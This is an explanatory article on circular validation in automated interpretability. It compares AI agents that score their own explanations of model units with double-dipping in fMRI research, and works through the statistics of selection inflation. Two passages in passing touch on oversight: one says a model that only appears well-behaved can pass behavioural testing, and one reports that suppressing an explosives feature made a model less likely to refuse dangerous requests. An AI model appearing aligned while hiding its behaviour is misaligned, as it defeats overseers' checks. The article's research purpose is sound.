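# Circular Validation in Automated Interpretability: When an Agent Designs the Tests of Its Own Explanations

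## How an interpreter agent explains part of a model and scores its explanation

Circular validation is the error of testing an explanation on the evidence that produced it. Automated interpretability, the use of AI systems to explain the insides of other AI systems, makes this error when an AI agent guesses what some part of a model responds to, writes test inputs based on that guess, and counts the responses as proof. The resulting score overstates how good the explanation is. Neuroscientists have found the same error in their own published results and call it circular analysis or double dipping.

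### Models, units and activations

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. Its developers write the training procedure, which sets the millions or billions of numbers used in those steps, but nobody writes down what any of the numbers is for. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the result an "interpretability gap", meaning that people know much less about how models work than about what they can do. They think the gap matters for safety because a model that only appears to behave well can go undetected when it is trained and tested on its outward behaviour.

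Researchers explain the model under study, called the *target model*, one *unit* at a time. A unit may be a neuron (a single number that the network computes at one stage of processing), an attention head (a component that moves information between positions in a text) or a learned feature. Each neuron or feature has an *activation*, a value that is high when the unit responds strongly to the input. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so their units have a separate activation at every token.

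Researchers use learned features because many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes any short description of those neurons wrong. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the target model's internal state as a sum of many candidate features, with only a few active at once. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one thing. In the notation of *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that do this kind of research, the state h is approximately b + Σ z_f d_f, where d_f is a fixed direction for feature f, z_f is the activation of that feature, and b is a constant.

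An *explanation* describes in words what a unit responds to or does, for example "names of European capitals". It must let someone with no other information about the unit predict which new inputs will activate it.

### The fixed explain-and-score procedure

In the mid-2010s, researchers read through neurons by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. That does not scale to models with hundreds of thousands of neurons, so in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used a language model instead. They collected the passages on which a GPT-2 neuron activated most, showed GPT-4 those passages and activations, and asked it for a short explanation. Then they gave GPT-4 the explanation without the activations and had it guess the activation at each token of a passage. The score is the correlation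 between the guessed and real activations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means the explanation was no help. This method is called simulation scoring, and the model that guesses is the *scorer*.

OpenAI, where the team worked, published explanations for all 307,200 neurons. A little over 1,000 of them, about a third of one percent, scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. A high score was also not a strong guarantee that an explanation was correct. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues found high error rates even among the method's most confident explanations.

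EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, turned the procedure into an open-source pipeline called Delphi. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran ten million tokens of text through the target model, then gave an explainer model 40 short activating passages for each feature, at a cost of about $200 per million features. Explanations based only on the strongest activations were specific and fitted those passages, but failed on weaker activations. When the passages were spread evenly across all levels of activation, some explanations were too broad to be informative.

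Delphi also brought in cheaper scores, two of which are now common:

- **Detection.** The scorer reads the explanation and a mixture of passages, and says for each whole passage whether it activates the unit.
- **Fuzzing.** The scorer reads passages in which some tokens carry marks, and says whether the marks sit on the tokens that activate the unit.

A hypothetical unit might activate on the word "bank" only in passages about rivers. The explanation "the word bank" would do well on fuzzing, because marks on "bank" match it. It would do worse on detection, because passages about money also contain the word but don't activate the unit.

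All these scores are noisy. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied one part of the pipeline at a time and measured how the scores changed. For simulation scores on a small language model, the random draw of example passages accounted for 59 percent of the variance, and the design of the autoencoder for less than 7 percent. For both simulation and detection, the ten best-scoring features under one draw overlapped with the ten best under another about as much as expected by chance, or less. The highest of many such scores is therefore partly due to luck.

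Still, the fixed procedure has the advantage of testing each explanation on a *held-out test set*, meaning inputs that played no part in forming, choosing or revising it. The explainer writes once and never sees its score, and the scorer uses passages the explainer did not read. OpenAI began to loosen this arrangement as early as 2023. It found that scores rose when GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples and revised its explanation after seeing how the neuron responded to them. It hoped that models would one day run the whole cycle of hypothesis and test, as human researchers do.

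### One run of an agent, step by step

An *interpreter agent* is an AI system that runs its own experiments on another model in order to explain it. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea. Its agent was a language model with a single command, which ran a hidden function on any input the agent chose. The functions stood in for units of a model, and the researchers knew the rule behind each. In one run, the function scored inputs from 0 to 1 by how closely they related to road transport. The agent tried various forms of transport to see whether land, sea or air scored highest, and the run stopped once the agent had a description.

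MAIA applied the method to real image networks. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4V, a model that reads both pictures and text, a written manual for two sets of Python commands. With the `System` commands, the agent names a unit in the target model, submits images, and gets back the unit's activations and copies of the images that highlight the regions with the strongest response. The `Tools` commands help it run experiments. The agent receives a task in plain words, such as describing one unit in one layer of an image classifier, and writes short programs to carry it out.

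The agent often starts with exemplars, the 15 images from a standard photo collection that activate the unit most. This step is optional but sensible. Schwettmann and colleagues had noticed that agents starting without examples tend to try words like "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal little about a function that responds only to arachnids.

The agent forms a hypothesis from the exemplars, such as that the unit responds to bow ties if many of them show one. It then writes *probe inputs*, which are texts or images made to test how the unit responds. To make an image, MAIA writes a prompt for an image generator. In one run, it compared a bow tie on a pet with a bow tie on a child to see whether the setting made a difference. It can also have an editing model replace only the bow tie with a plain shirt and check whether the activation falls. Probe inputs can show things that photo collections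 are unlikely to contain, such as a horse with antelope horns.

The agent then reads the activations and looks at the highlighted regions. If it can't interpret the regions, it can ask a new instance of GPT-4V, which has no information about the earlier experiments, what they have in common. Rott Shaham and colleagues added this tool to limit confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes. Results can also be misleading because the editor sometimes fails to remove an object, and the activation then stays high for a reason unrelated to the hypothesis.

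The agent logs what it considers worth keeping, revises its hypothesis, and repeats the process. At the end it writes a description and a short label, which the researchers scored on newly generated images. Even with the precautions, they found that MAIA needed human steering to avoid confirmation bias and conclusions based on small samples.

*AnyBottle* (2026), a project that still used MAIA in October 2026, tells the agent to try one to three prompts or edits at a time and to finish "when confident", with a limit of 25 rounds. A run therefore normally ends when the agent is confident, based on experiments it designed itself.

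### What the agents of 2025 and 2026 add

Some of the progress is engineering. The system in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) kept most of MAIA's commands, moved to a newer model, and let the agent's code reuse results from earlier experiments. The bigger change was the move to language models.

In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) built an agent that reads the ten passages that most activate a feature, drafts four rival explanations, and writes test text for each. After every test, it accepts the explanation, rejects it, refines it, or keeps it and tries a different text. For example, Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, described one feature as responding to English negative contractions with "n't". SAGE wrote new text to test "won't" and "don't", which a procedure that only reads a fixed set of passages cannot do. Neither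 word activated the feature, so SAGE narrowed the explanation to "can't".

SAGE accepts an explanation when text written to fit it strongly activates the feature. Han and colleagues also scored the finished explanations by the share of sentences written from them that activated the feature, and by the correlation on held-out passages. SAGE's gains over Neuronpedia were larger on the first measure, which takes its test sentences from the explanation itself. On a late layer of one model, the share rose from 0.12 for Neuronpedia to 0.67 for SAGE, while the correlation rose from 0.52 to 0.68. On a middle layer of another model, the share rose from 0.12 to 0.23 and the correlation stayed at 0.65.

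In 2026 agents moved from explaining what activates a unit to explaining what the unit does. The agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) studies the components of a circuit, a group of units that together carry out one task. In each round it reads the last results, states three to five hypotheses and designs the next experiments. These include activation patching, in which the agent replaces a component's output with its output on a different prompt and observes how the model's answer changes. The agent took an average of 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) also examines how the components connect.

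DAFI, the newest agent of this kind, examines both the inputs that activate a feature and the feature's effect on the model's output. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature that activates on "cat" and pushes the model towards words like "cute". To test the input side of its current hypothesis, DAFI has a language model write prompts that should activate the feature and near misses that should not. At least 80 percent of each group must behave as predicted. DAFI revises the hypothesis for up to ten rounds, stopping when it meets this criterion and two others. The near misses improve on SAGE's rule for accepting an explanation, but Liu and colleagues use the same criteria to end the loop and to count successes.

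An *in-loop score* is a number the agent sees while it can still revise its explanation, and it is easy to mistake for a result. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had their agent write 12 prompts that should activate a feature and 12 matched ones that should not, rate each hypothesis on seven metrics, and revise. They report that a revised explanation beat the original one-shot explanation for 79 percent of features with one model as the agent, and for 83 percent with another. These comparisons used the same seven metrics that had guided the revisions. Up to four revised candidates also competed against one original, so a random ranking would have favoured a revised one 80 percent of the time. With a third, weaker model, the figure was 64 percent, which is below chance. The win rates therefore cannot show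 that revision helped. Single cases are better evidence, such as a feature whose original explanation described technology troubleshooting but missed that the text was informal French.

People want these agents mainly because the work is slow. Haklay and colleagues call human expertise the bottleneck, and a single autoencoder for one layer of a model can have 16,000 features. MIT CSAIL, the laboratory behind MAIA, quotes Rott Shaham as saying the goal is an AI researcher that runs interpretability experiments by itself. Safety is the other motive. OpenAI wanted eventually to interpret its largest models to detect alignment and safety problems before and after deployment. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando asked their agent to find features related to explosives. It found one, and suppressing that feature made the target model less likely to refuse a dangerous request. For uses like these, a wrong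 explanation with a high score may well be worse than no explanation.

### "Trains"

Rott Shaham and colleagues mention a neuron that responds to trains or dogs. Suppose an agent looks at the exemplars for such a neuron, most of which happen to show trains, and guesses that the neuron responds to trains. It writes ten image prompts, such as a steam train in a station and a freight train in the snow. All ten images activate the neuron strongly, and the agent reports a score of ten out of ten.

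Every measurement in that report is correct, but the explanation misses half of what the neuron does. The agent believed the neuron responded to trains, so it had no reason to draw a dog and never did. The ten-out-of-ten result is equally compatible with a neuron that responds to vehicles in general. A thousand more trains would not distinguish between these explanations, and neither would a few bowls of fruit for contrast, since the neuron should be inactive for fruit under all of them.

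Drawing trains was reasonable while the agent was still finding out what the unit responds to, because at that stage it has to choose inputs based on its current guess. SAGE got from "n't" to "can't" this way. The results of this exploration help the agent decide what to revise, drop or try next, but it should not present them as confirmation of its final explanation. Confirmation requires inputs that neither shaped the explanation nor were derived from it. Ten new pictures of trains, drawn after the agent settled on its label, would meet only the first condition, and the test would still include no dogs.

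## Circular analysis in neuroscience: the cases, their size and the dispute

Neuroscientists who image the brain pick a few of its many parts and describe what those parts respond to. Around 2009, several of them pointed out that many published results used the same data both to pick the parts and to measure them, and worked out how much this could distort a result.

### Voxels, contrasts and regions of interest

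Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of nerve cells. The scanner divides the brain into *voxels*, small, roughly cube-shaped volumes of tissue. Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, report that each image contains between 40,000 and 500,000 voxels and that the scanner takes a new image every two or three seconds.

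Almost any task engages most of the brain, so researchers usually measure a *contrast*, the difference in a voxel's activity between two conditions, such as reading words and looking at patterns. They often average over a group of voxels called a *region of interest*, which they can define by anatomy (the whole amygdala, for instance) or by response, keeping the voxels that show a large contrast.

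The problem comes from selecting voxels by their measured response, which is the true response plus noise. A voxel can pass the selection threshold because of either, so the selected voxels have, on average, more favourable noise than voxels in general. A researcher who then measures the effect in the same data counts that noise as part of the effect. In new data the noise would be different, and the selected voxels' average response would fall back towards its true value.

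*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) states that using the same data for selection and measurement distorts the result unless the two are independent under the null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no effect. An analysis is circular if the way of choosing voxels would push the result in a particular direction even if the data were only noise. Choosing voxels with an outline of the amygdala from an atlas is not circular, because the atlas existed before the data.

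### Reading tasks from random numbers

Kriegeskorte and colleagues ran two common kinds of analysis on data they knew did not contain the effect being tested for. One was decoding, in which a classifier (a program that sorts data into categories) predicts what a person was seeing or doing from a pattern of brain activity. If it does better than chance, the pattern must contain information about what the person was seeing or doing.

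The brain data came from people who viewed pictures of objects in a scanner. In one task they judged whether the object was animate, and in the other whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the scanning runs to select voxels from the inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects, keeping each voxel that differed between any two conditions at p < 0.001. They then trained the classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. For each pair of conditions, the classifier gave a test pattern the label of the training pattern it correlated with more closely, so guessing would be right half the time.

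The classifier identified both the object's category and the task with more than 90 percent accuracy. The researchers then replaced the brain data with output from a random number generator and got equivalent results. Random numbers contain no information about the objects or tasks, so the selection step had produced all of the accuracy.

When they chose the voxels without using the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, task decoding also fell to chance, while category decoding dropped to about 75 percent and remained significant. The circular analysis had therefore produced similar accuracies for category, where it exaggerated a real effect, and for task, where the corrected analysis found no evidence of one.

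The split into training and test runs failed, although it looked proper, because the analysis had already used the test runs to help choose the voxels. It had kept those that happened to behave consistently across odd and even runs. A held-out test set for an interpreter agent can fail in the same way if the agent, or the person running it, has used those inputs to decide which unit to study.

Neuroscientists already knew not to test a classifier on its own training data. With 100 voxels and 100 data points, a linear classifier can always separate two groups perfectly, even if both come from the same distribution. Kriegeskorte and colleagues knew of no systems neuroscience paper that had tested a classifier on its training data. They argued that selecting voxels is a cruder form of training a classifier, because training gives each voxel a weight and selection gives each one a weight of 0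 or 1.

### A real region with a false detail

For the other demonstration, Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a scan of 18,000 voxels with four conditions, A, B, C and D. In the centre they placed a block of 100 voxels that was equally active in A and B and inactive in C and D. They added noise, smoothed the result, and searched the whole volume for voxels that responded more in A than in D, using a correction that kept the chance of any false cluster below 5 percent.

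The search found the block but got its outline slightly wrong, because noise raised some inactive voxels at the edge above the threshold and pushed some active ones below it. The researchers then averaged the region's activity in the same data and compared A with B, where the true difference was zero. Over 100 repetitions, the difference was significant at p < 0.05 in 20 cases and at p < 0.01 in 9, whereas a sound test would give about 5 and 1.

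This happens because A appears in both contrasts. A voxel whose measured response to A is raised by noise is more likely to pass the A−D cut, and the same noise then raises its A−B difference. When the researchers defined the region with separate data, the distortion disappeared.

In this example, unlike the decoding one, the region did respond to A, and the search had corrected for the number of voxels. Only the additional claim that the region prefers A to B was false. An agent could make the same mistake by correctly finding that a unit responds to vehicles and then claiming, from the same few activations, that it prefers trains.

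### How common it was in 2008

Kriegeskorte and colleagues read all 134 fMRI papers that *Nature*, *Science*, *Nature Neuroscience*, *Neuron* and the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2008. They found at least one non-independent analysis in 57 of them, or 42 percent. Another 20, about 14 percent, described their methods too briefly to tell.

The survey counted a paper among the 42 percent if it contained one such analysis, even if the paper's main claim depended on something else. It could not measure how large any of the distortions were. The figure shows how common the practice was in leading journals but gives little indication of how many findings were false, and the researchers did not conclude that 42 percent of the papers were wrong.

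They also suggested why circularity was so common. Selection moves results towards whatever the researcher selected for, usually the hypothesis, so they called circularity "the error that beautifies results". Authors, reviewers and editors all like clean results, so they have little reason to look for the error.

### The fusiform face area

An earlier dispute concerned the fusiform face area, a patch on the underside of the brain that responds more strongly to faces than to other objects. Many researchers took it to be specialised for faces, but in 2006 Grill-Spector and colleagues scanned it at unusually high resolution and reported small clusters inside it that were highly selective for other things. In *Does the fusiform face area contain subregions highly selective for nonfaces?* (2007), Baker, Hutchison and Kanwisher objected that the analysis had used the same measurements to identify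 which category each voxel responded to most and to measure how selective it was.

Suppose a voxel responds equally to faces, cars, animals and sculptures. Its four measured averages will still differ because of noise, and the highest will be, on average, about one standard error (the typical size of the noise in an average) above the true value. If a researcher labels each voxel in a region by its highest average, every voxel will appear to respond most to one category, but many of the labels would change in a second scan.

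An interpreter agent can easily repeat this circularity by naming a unit after the images that activate it most, then citing the high activations on those same images as evidence for the name.

### Brain and personality

The case that drew the most attention involved studies that reported very high correlations between brain activity and people's personality traits or feelings. In one, which Vul and colleagues quote, the distress of 13 people after a staged social rejection correlated at 0.88 with activity in the anterior cingulate cortex. In another, proneness to anxiety correlated at 0.96 with the brain's response to angry speech.

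Vul and colleagues thought these numbers were too high to be possible. No measurement is perfectly repeatable, and noise in either of two measures weakens the correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Reliability is how well a measure agrees with itself when repeated. "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition" puts it at no more than about 0.8 for personality scales and 0.7 for fMRI. Even a perfect true correlation would then appear as √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.75, which the paper gives as 0.74. Its literature search found 55 articles with 274 significant correlations, many of them above this limit.

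The methods sections rarely explained how the correlations were computed, so Vul and colleagues asked the researchers and received replies about 53 articles. In 28 of these, the researchers had correlated the trait with every voxel separately, kept the voxels that correlated strongly, and reported the correlation in just those voxels, using the same data throughout. By the final count, this procedure had produced 66 of the 78 implausible correlations, those above 0.74.

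To show the effect of circular selection, Vul and colleagues simulated 1,000 experiments, each with 10 people and 10,000 voxels of pure noise. The voxels that passed a threshold of p < 0.01 had very high correlations with the simulated trait, and the scatter plots looked convincing. They also compared real temperatures on Adak Island in Alaska with 3,315 financial instruments over ten trading days. They kept the instruments that correlated most strongly with the temperature and reported a spurious average correlation of −0.87.

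Circular selection can also create an apparent difference between groups. Vul and colleagues discuss a 2006 study of jealousy in which the researchers chose one brain area because its activity correlated with jealousy in men, and another because its activity did so in women. The correlation in the first area was 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women, while in the second it was 0.88 in women and −0.07 in men. Selection had inflated only one of the two correlations in each area, so random data could have produced the same apparent sex difference.

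### The defence

The paper first circulated under the title "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience" and drew sharp replies. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*, complained that it went so far as to demand that authors retract or restate results. Lieberman, Berkman and Wager wrote the fullest defence, *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009).

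They said that critics had misunderstood the method. A whole-brain regression tests every voxel for a correlation with the trait, using a threshold corrected for the number of tests, and the voxels that pass are the finding. The correlation reported for those voxels only describes them. Nobody runs a second test on it, so they argued that there is no circular inference.

The two sides disagreed less about the search itself than it seemed. In their *Reply to comments on "Puzzlingly high correlations"* (2009), Vul and colleagues agreed that a properly corrected search is a sound way to find voxels with some correlation. They objected to the size of the reported correlations, and noted that the defenders also accepted that these were inflated. The two sides still disputed whether anyone took the inflated numbers seriously as a measure of strength. Vul and colleagues quoted a 2005 paper, co-written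 by Lieberman, which said that activity in one brain area explained 74 percent of the variance in how accurately people sensed their own bodies, against 16 percent for a questionnaire. That comparison seems to treat the 74 percent as a measure of strength, even though it came from a circular analysis and the 16 percent did not.

The defence therefore supports the claim that a correlation exists, but not that it is strong. An agent's score is a claim about strength, since a score of 0.9 is supposed to mean that the explanation predicts the unit well, not just slightly better than chance.

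Lieberman and colleagues also argued that noise alone rarely produces large correlations in samples of typical size. The studies in the survey averaged 18 people, while the noise simulation had used 10. Vul and colleagues replied that the comparison should use only the studies that had reported correlations of 0.8, which averaged 12 people and had at most 16.

The defenders estimated the bias at only about 0.12, the difference between the survey's average non-independent and independent correlations. This is a poor measure of the bias because the two groups were different studies of different questions, and the independent correlations were probably too high as well, since journals mostly publish significant results. The defenders replied that the independent values might instead be too low, because regions chosen for a strong average response tend to vary little between people. Vul and colleagues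 compared these values with correlations from regions chosen by anatomy alone, which should not have this problem, and found no difference.

### Small samples

In *Big Correlations in Little Studies* (2009), Tal Yarkoni agreed that the correlations were inflated, probably by more than Vul and colleagues had suggested, but argued that the main cause was small samples combined with strict thresholds.

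In his example, a researcher picks ten brain regions by anatomy before seeing any data, so the choice of voxels isn't circular. The true correlation with the trait is 0.4 in every region, and the threshold is p < 0.005. With only 20 people, a measured correlation has to reach 0.6 to be significant. Each region has a 13 percent chance of reaching 0.6, and the correlations that do average 0.69. At p < 0.001, a stricter threshold common in whole-brain searches, a true correlation of 0.3 has an average measured value of 0.73 when it is significant.

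The same arithmetic explains why small studies in this literature report strong correlations in a few isolated spots. If half the brain correlates weakly with a trait, a small study will find one or two spots where the correlation looks enormous and miss the rest, and the researcher will probably conclude that those spots are special. *The relation between statistical power and inference in fMRI* (2017) later found this pattern in real data. Samples of 30 people drawn from a large set of scans each had fewer significant voxels than the full set, but the effects in those voxels were much stronger.

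Yarkoni's best evidence was two studies by the same research group. The correlation between a personality trait and activity in the anterior cingulate ranged from −0.63 to −0.84 in the study of 14 people, but was −0.28 in the study of 53.

The two accounts are compatible. In Yarkoni's example, the researcher selects results rather than voxels, by reporting only the regions that reach significance. If the researcher measured those regions again in new people and reported every result, the correlations would average about 0.4. Vul and colleagues compared the problem to the file drawer, the habit of publishing successes but not failures. A circular analysis makes the same kind of selection within a single study, among thousands of voxels. They confirmed Yarkoni's pattern in their own survey, where larger studies reported smaller correlations whether or not the analysis was independent.

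The disagreement matters mostly for choosing a remedy. Independent data remove the selection bias, but the estimate is still imprecise if the sample is small. Larger samples reduce the noise that causes this bias, but the estimate remains circular when the same data are used for selection and testing.

### Measuring the inflation directly

The surest way to find out how much a circular analysis has inflated a result is to redo it on the same data without the circularity. When Vul and colleagues wrote their reply, they knew of only one such reanalysis of a correlation, by Poldrack and Mumford. Poldrack and Mumford used some scanning runs to choose the voxels and others to measure the correlation, which fell from about 0.81 in the circular analysis to about 0.56. The variance explained fell by about half, from 66 percent to 31 percent.

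The drop of 0.25 is about twice the defenders' estimate of 0.12, though one dataset is not enough to show what is typical. The drop may also understate the problem, because the same people were in both sets of runs and any peculiarity of that group affected both. Vul and colleagues acknowledged that splitting the data by person might be the better test.

Poldrack and Mumford's work also counts against part of the original criticism. They found correlations above 0.8 even in regions chosen with independent data, so a study can observe correlations above 0.74 without circular selection. A surprisingly high correlation is a good reason to ask how the researchers obtained it, but it does not prove that they did anything wrong.

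### Since 2009

In *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues, 2010), five researchers from different sides of the argument answered the same questions. Four rejected circular estimates as measures of effect size. The fifth, Martin Lindquist, thought they could still be informative when the effect is large or the noise small, but preferred unbiased methods. Vul guessed that a third to a half of published fMRI papers contained some slight distortion. Poldrack was sure that some published findings were entirely noise, but thought this relatively uncommon.

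Evidence from later years is less complete than the 2008 survey. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) still lists circular analysis among the errors that keep appearing in journals. In its example, researchers record single neurons and find that a treatment has no overall effect, so they divide the neurons into those that were quiet before the treatment and those that were active. The quiet neurons then seem to fire faster after the treatment and the active ones slower. But some neurons were in the quiet group only because their first reading happened to be low, and their next reading would have been higher even without the treatment.

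*Neuroplasticity in Post-Stroke Aphasia* (2020) reviewed 86 imaging studies of language after a stroke for a wide range of flaws. Among the major flaws outside its main categories, circular regions of interest were the most common, and it cites ten papers that had them. Eight of the ten defined a region in one group of people and then compared that group with another, much like the jealousy study. Ten of 86 is about 12 percent, which is not comparable with the 42 percent figure because the review counted only major flaws and covered a single clinical field.

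*Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2023) gives a much larger number, estimating that circular reasoning affected more than three thousand studies of brain networks in a decade. However, Rubinov uses the term for a different problem from double dipping. In these studies, researchers test a new idea against a very weak alternative that leaves out well-known facts, and the idea wins because it restates those facts. The result may replicate perfectly and still add nothing new. The estimate is therefore little evidence of how common double dipping is, but the problem it measures is another way for an explanation to pass a test that it could hardly fail.

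### What determines the size of the distortion

The distortions in these cases range from slight to total, depending mostly on how much noise the data contain and how strongly the selection depends on that noise.

Suppose the true effect is μ and each measurement of it has standard error s. A researcher keeps a measurement only if it exceeds a threshold t. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the measurements that survive average

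μ + s × λ((t − μ)/s)

where λ(a) is the height of the standard normal curve at a, divided by the area to the right of a. The second term is the inflation. It is close to zero when the true effect is far above the threshold, because nearly every measurement passes and there is little selection. When the true effect is far below the threshold, only lucky measurements pass, and their average ends up just above t almost regardless of μ. That is why Yarkoni's significant correlations hardly changed with the real ones. Collecting more data shrinks s, which falls by half when the number of measurements quadruples.

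The overestimate also grows with the number of candidates, but slowly. If the candidates are equally good and their noise is independent, the best of 4 will appear about 1.0 standard errors better than it is, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9.

Selection distorts results more when it is less constrained. Kriegeskorte and colleagues note that a region made of one connected cluster can't fit the noise very closely, whereas voxels picked from anywhere, or sorted by their response, can fit it much better.

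The last factor is how closely the selection criterion is related to the final measure, which can be hard to see. Choosing voxels by A+B and then testing A−B is safe with equal amounts of data for A and B, at least when the noise in different measurements is independent. Unequal amounts bias the test, even though a high total seems to favour neither condition. If there are n_A measurements of A and n_B of B, each with independent noise of variance σ², the covariance between the estimated sum and the estimated difference is σ²(1/n_A − 1/n_B). This is negative when A has more data. The estimate of B is then noisier, so the selected voxels tend to be those where noise has raised B, and the test is biased towards B.

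Researchers cannot subtract the inflation afterwards because it depends on the true effect and the noise, neither of which they know exactly. Kriegeskorte and colleagues therefore recommend using independent data unless researchers can show that the selection is harmless.

Interpreter agents consider far fewer candidates than a brain scan has voxels, but they often test each one on very few inputs. Suppose four explanations each predict a unit correctly 70 percent of the time, and each is tested on its own set of 12 probe inputs. The highest of the four scores will average about 83 percent. With 120 probe inputs each, it will average about 74 percent. More inputs reduce this chance error, but not the error of the agent that drew only trains.

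## Tracing which data shaped an explanation and which data scored it

An agent's score is reliable only to the extent that the data used to test the explanation are separate from the data used to produce it. To verify this, an auditor lists every point in the pipeline where data can influence the explanation, then checks whether any of the same data were used to compute the reported score.

### Routes by which data reach an explanation

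Most pipelines have seven such points:

1. The choice of unit. A researcher or agent picks a unit because it responded selectively to certain inputs. Those responses probably look better than new ones would.
2. The first exemplars. The agent bases its first guess on the inputs that activate the unit most.
3. The probe inputs. The agent writes inputs, reads the activations and changes the explanation to fit them.
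4. The in-loop scores. The agent sees how well its explanation did and revises the weak parts.
5. The stopping rule. A run that ends at the first good score will sometimes end at a lucky one.
6. The choice among candidates. The agent proposes several explanations and keeps the one with the highest score.
7. The developers' tuning. Developers adjust the agent's instructions and thresholds after seeing how it does on some units, then report results on the same units.

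The developers' tuning is the hardest to trace because it happens before the run and isn't recorded in the agent's log. Inputs that helped an agent explain one feature can also shape its explanation of a later one. DAFI, the agent that Liu and colleagues built, stores its successful revisions as reusable "skills" and applies them to later features, so an auditor has to look at the agent's earlier work as well.

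None of these routes is wrong in itself. The score becomes unreliable when it comes from inputs that also entered by one of them.

### Defining the inflation

Let D be the inputs behind a reported score, h the explanation that the pipeline produced with their help, and S(h, D) the score of h on those inputs. Let D′ be new inputs from the same population. Then

inflation = E[S(h, D)] − E[S(h, D′)]

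where E stands for the average over many repetitions of the whole pipeline, each with its own draw of inputs.

Inflation is the difference between two scores of the same explanation on different inputs, so comparing a revised explanation with the original does not measure it, even if the revised one scores much higher. In a single run, this difference also includes luck and can be negative. To estimate the average inflation, a researcher can score many finished explanations on new inputs and average the drops in score. Poldrack and Mumford made this kind of comparison with brain scans.

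The researcher also has to specify the population. For the agent that drew only trains, the population was the images an agent draws when it believes a neuron responds to trains. New images from that population would give the same perfect score, so the inflation would be zero. Inflation measures only the error that comes from reusing data, so an explanation can be badly incomplete even when inflation is zero.

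### Chance in a network that always gives the same response

Brain scans of a person viewing the same picture twice give two different measurements, but a neural network returns the same activation each time it is given the same input. An agent may therefore seem to have no noise to select, which would rule out the neuroscientists' problem here.

An explanation is supposed to hold for inputs that nobody has tried yet, but the inputs an agent has tried depend on chance. Suppose a unit responds to any French text, and 40 percent of the French passages in a collection are about computers. An agent reads five activating passages, four of which happen to be about computers, and writes the explanation "French text about computers". This explanation correctly predicts 80 percent of the activating passages it came from, but only 40 percent of new ones. About 9 percent of draws of five passages would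 contain at least four about computers, so an agent that explains thousands of units will draw many such unrepresentative samples.

The agent and its tools are also random. A language model usually writes different hypotheses and test prompts each time it runs, and an image generator makes different pictures from the same prompt. These differences change the score even if the target model and the explanation stay the same.

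The effect can be large, as shown by the feature from Marin-Llobet and Ferrando whose original explanation missed that the text was informal French. Their agent wrote four revised explanations, all describing informal French in discussions of technology. It tested them with prompts that should and should not activate the feature, and calculated Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' average activations divided by their typical spread. The values were 2.53, 2.24, 1.39 and −0.72. The explanations with values of 1.39 and −0.72 have nearly identical wording, yet the negative value means that the prompts meant to activate the feature activated it less than the other prompts did.

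The target model would have given the same activations for the same prompts, so the differences must come from the prompts. In this case, an agent that kept the explanation with the highest d would mostly be choosing the set of prompts that happened to score highest.

The objection succeeds in just one situation, when a researcher cares only about a fixed collection of photographs and tests every photograph in it. There is then no sampling, and the result is a fact about that collection. Few researchers want an explanation for so limited a purpose.

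### The best of ten useless explanations

Another hypothetical example shows how much choosing the best candidate can raise a score. An agent proposes ten explanations, all unrelated to the unit. For each explanation, it generates 20 new images and predicts whether each will produce a high or low activation. Every prediction has a 50 percent chance of being right.

A single useless explanation has about a 2 percent chance of getting at least 15 of its 20 images right. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is

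1 − (1 − 0.0207)¹⁰ ≈ 0.19

or about 19 percent. The highest of the ten scores averages 13.4 out of 20, which is about 67 percent. On another 20 images the winner would average 50 percent, so the inflation is 17 percentage points.

All 200 images were new when the agent generated them, and the agent wrote each explanation before generating the images that tested it. The reported score is inflated because the agent uses the scores to choose an explanation and then reports that explanation's score.

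Testing the candidates one at a time does not help. If the agent stops at the first explanation that gets 15 or more images right, and returns the best of ten if none does, the reported score still averages 67 percent. With a limit of three attempts, the best score would average about 59 percent.

As with voxels, the inflation shrinks when one candidate is far better than the others or when the sample is larger. With 200 images per explanation, the best of ten useless explanations would score about 55 percent on average.

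### How SAIA evaluates itself

SAIA, the agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, looks for the visual attributes that an image model relies on to recognise an object. It might find that a model recognises vases partly by the flowers in them.

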